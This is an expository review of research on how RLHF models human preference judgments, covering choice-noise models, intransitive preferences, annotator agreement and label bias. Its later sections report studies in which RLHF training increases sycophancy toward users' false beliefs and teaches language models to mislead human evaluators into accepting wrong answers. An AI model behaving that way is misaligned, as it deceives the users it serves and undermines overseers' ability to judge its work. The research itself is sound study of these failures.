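Marklund and Van Roy tested this on two simulated people with the same goal, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices, with an average error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 15,000 comparisons. The grid had only 25 cells, yet this was eight times as many comparisons as the delivery experiment collected. They had made the problem harder by removing all pairs of clips that ended in the same place. Learning was faster when every clip ended in the same place.

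Their theory doesn't cover every case. It assumes, roughly, that the person expects the effects of any one clip to fade in the long run. Marklund and Van Roy also show that if people judge by regret while holding false beliefs, none of the three models recovers the right goals.

The delivery data barely distinguish regret from bootstrapped return. When two clips start in the same place and nothing is random, V*(start) cancels, so both models predict the same choices for a person with correct beliefs. A better test would give participants a false map and check which model still recovers the rewards they were taught.

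### What people expect of the agent

Even someone who knows the environment perfectly has to guess how well the AI system will act in it. Whether a road along a cliff is a good route, for example, depends on the driver's skill. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people judge a clip by what they expect that particular agent to do, and tests whether changing their expectations changes their judgments.

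In one experiment, 259 people recruited online were told that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

People who saw the crash gave more cautious answers than people who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairings of one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than they were less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

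The result is also somewhat fragile, because 46 people remained in each group after attention checks and balancing, and Dandekar and colleagues analysed only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The study therefore shows that such an effect exists among confident, attentive participants, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect among annotators in general.

Still, a short video is unlikely to have changed how much people value speed or safety. A learner that uses the standard model would have to attribute the difference to values anyway, because the model allows no other explanation.

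Should annotators just be told how good the agent is? Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a grid with dangerous cliffs, where the agent took a random action some fraction of the time:

| Agent's random actions | Average return if the annotator assumes none | Average return if the annotator assumes the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
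| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the agent helped when it was clumsy, but at 10% an annotator who overestimated the agent produced a better policy. So telling annotators about an agent's limitations seems sensible, though it won't always improve the policy.

### Changing the people instead of the model

If people don't choose as the model assumes, a developer could try to influence them to do so. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026). Some participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret, others learned to calculate one of these quantities, and a third group answered a different question. Control groups received none of these interventions.

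| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity with each clip | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Reword the question | 9 | small | not significant |

The first intervention is only a proof of concept, since a developer who could display the true reward wouldn't need to learn it. Rewording the question takes the least effort of the interventions. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

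Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried new wordings of the question in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the van's prospects after the clip, including any luck in the tunnels. This didn't shift answers significantly towards the model they intended, but it did shift them towards regret.

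When training didn't carry over to the second game, the researchers suspected fatigue. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned to add up rewards. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted the summed-reward model. The untrained people's results agree with the original delivery experiment, although the two research teams overlap.

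I would put limited weight on the p-values, most of which are below 0.01 for the successful interventions. The tests compare individual answers, and ten people can supply nearly 500 of them. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of answers.

The interventions usually improved the learned policies as well, with one exception. People who learned to calculate summed reward followed the summed-reward model more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers produced comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. Part of the explanation may be that these people made fewer errors, so their answers contained less information about the size of the rewards, which under summed reward has to be inferred from errors.

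Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their values without changing the values. They can check whether this worked in the delivery game because they assigned the rewards. Nobody could check it for essays or medical advice, where training that makes annotators more consistent might also change what they think is good.

### What a toy task can establish

These games are especially useful because researchers know the rewards. A researcher who asks people to compare essays sees only their choices, and can explain almost any choice by adjusting the assumed rewards. In the delivery game the rewards are fixed in advance, so 50 people are enough to refute the claim that everyone compares only summed reward.

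We can't tell from fifty people playing one game how large the departure is elsewhere. The participants pursued dollar amounts somebody else had chosen, on a map they could see in full. An annotator who compares two legal briefs has to work out what matters and may not notice the decisive error. The games also provide little evidence about the shape of the error curve, because the researchers didn't set out to measure how often people err at each size of gap.

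For chatbots, the choice between regret and summed reward may hardly matter yet. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the two models. The difference would return if people compared unfinished work by assistants that act over many steps. For example, summed reward might favor an assistant that had completed three easy subtasks, while regret might favor one that had laid the groundwork for the whole job.

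### Preferences that run in a circle

Summed reward, regret and bootstrapped return all give each clip a single number. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) found that some people made intransitive choices, which can't be explained by giving each option a single number.

He used five gambles. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less, but its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, so gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Participants saw the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Eight Harvard students compared every pair 20 times over five weeks.

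The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. Under the Boltzmann formula, the log-odds of these choices add up to a prediction that the student would choose a over e more than 99% of the time, but the student did so 15% of the time.

Tversky's explanation is that people choose the higher payoff when the probabilities are close, but the higher probability when the difference is large. One student described doing almost exactly this, and still doubted that it could lead to circular preferences. An annotator could similarly choose the livelier of two responses whenever they look about equally accurate. Over a chain of comparisons, small losses of accuracy could add up until the annotator preferred the first response to the last.

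Tversky was looking for circular preferences, so he selected the eight students, out of 18, whose answers in a preliminary session had suggested them. Among 36 new students, 13 met the same criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did with gambles whose probabilities were further apart. The experiment shows that circular preferences can occur, but not how common they are.

Statisticians have since disputed Tversky's evidence that some people have intransitive preferences. His own test found significant violations of transitivity in five students, but later analyses reduced this to between one and three, according to *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020). Regenwetter and colleagues argued in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking. On their account, a person's ranking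 may be consistent at every moment but change over time.

Boltzmann rationality can fail even if that defence of transitivity is right. Suppose a person is equally likely to hold the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Each ranking is transitive, but the person chooses a over b two-thirds of the time, and likewise b over c and c over a. No fixed set of returns can produce those frequencies under Boltzmann rationality.

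More recent work tends to support Tversky. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed his data and six replications, and found that a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time fitted most participants well. Many of these participants had majority choices that formed cycles of the kind the model predicts. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on noise. Researchers designed all these gambles to reveal cycles, so ordinary comparisons of trajectories may produce far fewer.

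### Errors with a pattern

The Boltzmann formula is also used to predict how people act, but its predictions can be wrong when some options are similar. Bobu and colleagues give a version of the red-bus problem in *LESS is More* (2020), where adding two near-copies of the route on the right lowers the predicted probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.25.

They argue that the problem is unusually hard to avoid with trajectories, because a path through space always has countless near-copies, whereas Luce had in mind separate, clearly different options. Their model corrects for similarity between trajectories.

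Comparing clips in pairs avoids this distortion, but people can still repeat the same mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that models of noisy but nearly optimal behaviour fail when people err systematically. Their model assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of separate trajectories, which links a person's choices at different times. If someone takes an inefficient route once, the model raises the probability that they will do so again within the same episode. It predicted people's behaviour as well as models that imitate human data, while using far less of that data.

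Asking each annotator for a second answer would reveal habitual errors in comparisons, as it does differences in values. If 27% of annotators habitually favour the worse response, 27% will choose it twice, compared with about 7% if every annotator has an independent 27% chance of error on each answer.

Lindner and El-Assady conclude that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. Conscientious people may judge an agent differently from careless people, and an expert can assess things a novice can't. A doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn, get tired and lose interest during a session, but most models assume they stay the same.

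Lindner and El-Assady's position paper presents no new data, but the experiments support parts of it. Tversky's students differed from one another, a video of a crash changed people's answers about driving, and a long lesson on regret seems to have tired participants. However, each added parameter creates another way to explain the same choices, and Lindner and El-Assady accept that realistic models will probably make learning harder. To estimate a separate β for each annotator and situation, a developer would need repeated answers from the same people under varied conditions, along with some comparisons whose right answer is already known.

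## Evidence from preference labels for language models

Chatbot developers collect far more comparisons than researchers have in studies using delivery vans or gambles, but they keep less information about each one. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, describes interfaces that let annotators call a tie or mark their preference on a scale of up to eight points. Almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Most pairs also get only one answer. To measure how noisy people's choices are, we need the few datasets in which several people judged the same pair or one person judged it twice.

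### Agreement with others and with oneself

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators of its 2022 HH-RLHF dataset about 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to judge pairs from that dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

Recent agreement rates on other tasks vary widely. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of responses. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests automated evaluators of AI agents, three annotators were unanimous on 77 of 150 pairs, an average agreement of 68% between any two of them. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

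Much of the disagreement between annotators may come from near-ties. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers. When both had a preference, they agreed fairly well. Without a tie option, many of these choices would be close to random, as the Boltzmann model predicts for responses of nearly equal value.

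People also disagree with their own earlier labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to their own ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on stored personal information. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later and chose the same response 68.0% of the time.

We can convert agreement rates into error rates if we ignore ties and assume that all pairs are equally hard and that errors are independent:

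| Agreement between two answers | Probability of choosing the better response | Difference in value at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 67% | 0.7 |
| 68% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 89% | 2.1 |

A typical comparison is therefore about as hard as A versus B or B versus C in the worked example. People in one study agreed with themselves about as often as people in another study agreed with each other. If both rates held for the same people on the same pairs, most of their disagreement would be noise rather than a difference in values, but the studies used different tasks, so we can't conclude that.

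Errors seem to be more common in close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones, but with so few answers the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Annotators in *STATe-of-Thoughts* were more consistent when a language model gave the two arguments very different scores. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two. These results fit Boltzmann rationality, but they would fit any other S-shaped curve equally well.

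### What a cycle proves

A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes gives circular answers too. If a person with β = 1 compares each pair of trajectories with returns of 3, 2 and 0 once, their answers form a cycle about 6% of the time. If the three returns are equal, this happens 25% of the time. A few cycles in single answers are therefore no evidence against the model. A cycle that occurs more often in one direction than in the other would be better evidence, because both directions are equally likely under the Luce Product Rule.

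Most published cycle rates for chatbot responses come from language models used in place of human annotators. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, all of which Boltzmann noise could produce. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that such averages hide large differences between documents. Each judge compared eight summaries of each document, and most documents produced no cycles. On the worst document, 30.4% of triples formed cycles, slightly more than coin flips would produce on average.

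There is less evidence about people. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Cycles in pooled answers would be weak evidence about individuals, because majority preferences can form a cycle even if every labeller is consistent. Adding labellers wouldn't necessarily remove such cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if labellers' rankings of three responses are random, the chance of a majority cycle stays above a fixed level however many labellers there are.

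### Whether the probabilities are right

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. For example, in pairs where the model gives the favoured response an 80% probability, people should choose that response 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models against how often they pick the one correct answer out of four, rather than how often people choose each response. Tests against human choice rates are hard to find.

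A good result on a calibration test could still mislead if each pair of responses had only one label. Suppose that people choose the better response 60% of the time in half the pairs and almost always in the other half. A model that predicts 80% for every pair is calibrated, but it infers a reward gap of 1.4 units for each pair, when the true gap is 0.4 in half the pairs and very large in the other half. To detect this error, a developer needs repeated labels for the same pairs.

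### Errors that more labels don't remove

Averaging many answers reduces independent errors. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human data into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of at least 0.966 out of 1. But a bias that annotators share would appear in both halves, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimates measure value.

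Suppose response A is worth 0.3 units more than response B, but B's greater length adds 0.5 units to its appeal. At β = 1, people choose A 45% of the time instead of 57%. With 100 labels, A has roughly a one in seven chance of winning a majority. With 10,000 labels, it has almost no chance, so the extra data make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking.

A consistent bias toward long responses is compatible with the Boltzmann model. If length adds the same 0.5 units to every long response, the log-odds still sum to zero around every closed loop, and the fitted probabilities match people's choices exactly. The learner recovers each response's value plus a bonus for length, and it can't separate the two from the choices alone. The same is true of a steady preference for a confident tone.

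Wu's experiments illustrate the difference between noise and bias. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of its labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses; for the larger model, it took 33%. Accuracy fell much more slowly, and the smaller model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of labels swapped. This roughly matches the Boltzmann formula, under which random swaps leave the order of responses intact and a small gap halves when 25% of labels are wrong.

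Wu then reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which nearly eliminated the signal in both models. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest gaps weakened it much less. Wu describes the first test as simulating errors on ambiguous pairs, but a Boltzmann-rational person is never more likely to choose the worse response than the better one. Reversing every label in that group therefore simulates a systematic bias rather than a large amount of noise.

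Some biases may not come from people. When Wu swapped half of the labels, which removes all information from them, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.39.

In Wu's experiment, participants chose a response, and a second page then showed them the other one and asked them to justify picking it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such switches. This suggests that asking annotators for reasons is a weak check on their labels. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because participants chose before the switch.

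### How a small bias towards agreement grows

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a bias in people's choices can increase it. The possible responses to a prompt that contains a false belief can be divided into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

1. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, take the log-odds that people choose the agreeing one. The average, weighted by how often the reference policy produces each response, measures the labellers' bias.
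2. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing responses get a higher average reward than the correcting ones by exactly this amount.
3. KL-regularised training shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards, by the formula given earlier. Light training therefore makes agreement more common whenever the average gap is positive.

Suppose labellers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, whichever two responses they see. A reference policy that agrees with 20% of false beliefs will then agree with 27% of them after training with a penalty weight of 1, 65% with 0.2 and 94% with 0.1. Lowering the penalty weight strengthens the effect of training, so even a mild preference among labellers can lead to nearly constant agreement.

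Training doesn't always make agreement more common when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is slightly below that of the corrections, so very light training makes agreement less common. At a penalty weight of 1, agreement still rises, because training mostly removes the tenth response and favours the other nine.

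Shapira and colleagues then tested three public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to agree and 64 with an instruction to correct the mistake. The agreeing responses got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They also generated several responses from another language model and selected the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the selected response more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement got the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others. A version of that language model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

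These results support the last step of the explanation better than the first. The reward models scored correction higher than agreement on most prompts. Where they scored agreement higher, style may be part of the reason, since the two instructions could also produce differences in tone. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure people's bias on these prompts, but they cite an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because that person may hold the false belief.

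### A reward that contradicts the bias

The second step can fail if no logistic model fits people's choices. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses. Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user's mistake. The reference policy produces a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Comparison | People choose the first | Fitted model predicts |
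|---|---|---|
| a over b | 49% | 43% |
| a over c | 41% | 40% |
| a over d | 13% | 50% |
| b over c | 36% | 47% |
| b over d | 98% | 58% |
| c over d | 6% | 60% |

People prefer response b to d, d to c, and c to b, so no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, mainly because people nearly always choose b over d. But the best-fitting rewards are on average 0.07 lower for the responses that agree than for those that correct.

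In this example, the misfit happens to reduce sycophancy. If c and d were the agreeing responses instead, with the same numbers, the labellers' average log-odds would favour correction but the reward would favour agreement.

Which of the two is "wrong" depends partly on how one measures the labellers' bias. The agreeing responses win only 48% of their comparisons with correcting ones, and the fitted reward follows these win rates, as it did in the Borda count results. The log-odds show a bias in the opposite direction because they give much more weight to the lopsided comparison of b with d.

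Shapira and colleagues also prove that the reward must favour agreement if the average log-odds favour it strongly enough relative to the fitted model's average error on these pairs. In the example, the error is about 17 percentage points, but it would have to be below 0.6 for this result to apply. Real preferences may rarely form such an extreme cycle, but a developer can't measure the error without knowing how often people choose each response.

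### A different β for each comparison

A developer who suspects that some labels are biased could give them less influence. Horter and colleagues do this by assigning a separate β to every comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the response the person chose reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. The formula is then

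$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a label with D = 0.3 got a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 got a β of 0.05.

Horter and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from two datasets designed to elicit cognitive biases and paired an unbiased answer to each question with a biased one. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train a language model. On CogBias, the larger dataset, the language model trained with the new method gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 2% after training with a fixed β of 1. On the smaller dataset, it gave the unbiased answer 49.2% of the time, compared with about 10% with a fixed β, but the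 test set had only 21 questions. Performance on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, didn't change significantly.

The failure with a fixed β follows from the formula. If the biased answer wins 75% of comparisons, its fitted reward is 1.1 units higher when β is 1, and any other positive β only rescales this gap. The new method can reverse the ranking because its β depends on which answer the person chose. If β is 0.95 for one unbiased label and 0.05 for each of three biased ones, the best fit puts the unbiased answer about 2.6 units ahead.

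This β weights the label rather than measuring how noisily someone chooses, and the probabilities of the two choices no longer sum to one. The benefit disappeared when Horter and colleagues made β depend only on the question.

The correction therefore comes from the judge. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the types of bias that the judge recognised over 85% of the time, and by at most one point for four types that it could barely recognise. The method also needed 20 annotated examples of each type to show where to reverse the judge's verdicts. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training directly on the judge's verdicts, so it isn't clear how much the human labels add. Every question also had a known unbiased answer, which is rarely true of requests to a chatbot.

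Earlier work let β vary between people. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) simulated four teachers, each reliable about a different part of a task. Sending each comparison to the most reliable teacher, instead of a random one, raised the average final reward on a simulated walking task from 259 to 890. The experiment assumed that the most reliable teacher for each comparison was already known.

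*Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper, estimates people's reliability from their choices, assuming that everyone has the same values. If one person chooses A over B 88.1% of the time and another does so 73.1% of the time, their log-odds are 2 and 1, so the first person's β is twice the second's. The ratio should be the same for every pair of options. But a person with unusual values may look unreliable and lose influence, and a bias that everyone shares doesn't affect the ratios, so the method can't detect it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, but this can also miss a bias, since somebody who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent.

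### Convincing without being correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) avoided this difficulty by using tasks with known answers. The researchers used RLHF to train language models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each output was correct. The training made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

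The rise in accepted errors is an example in real people of the pattern that Lang and colleagues describe in their proof of deceptive inflation. It is compatible with Boltzmann rationality, because the evaluators may have chosen sensibly given their beliefs and what they had time to check. The experiment is weaker evidence about evaluators with more time or better tools, who might have caught more of the mistakes.

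Without the known answers, the same approvals would have looked like progress. The problem is harder for essays or advice, which have no answer key. A researcher could pad a response and measure how much more often people choose it. This would show that length affects their choices, but not whether those choices are mistakes, since some readers may want a longer explanation. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend it only for biases that psychologists have studied for a long time. A developer could measure a bias on questions with known answers and subtract it elsewhere, but would have to assume that the same liking for length or confidence is a mistake there too.
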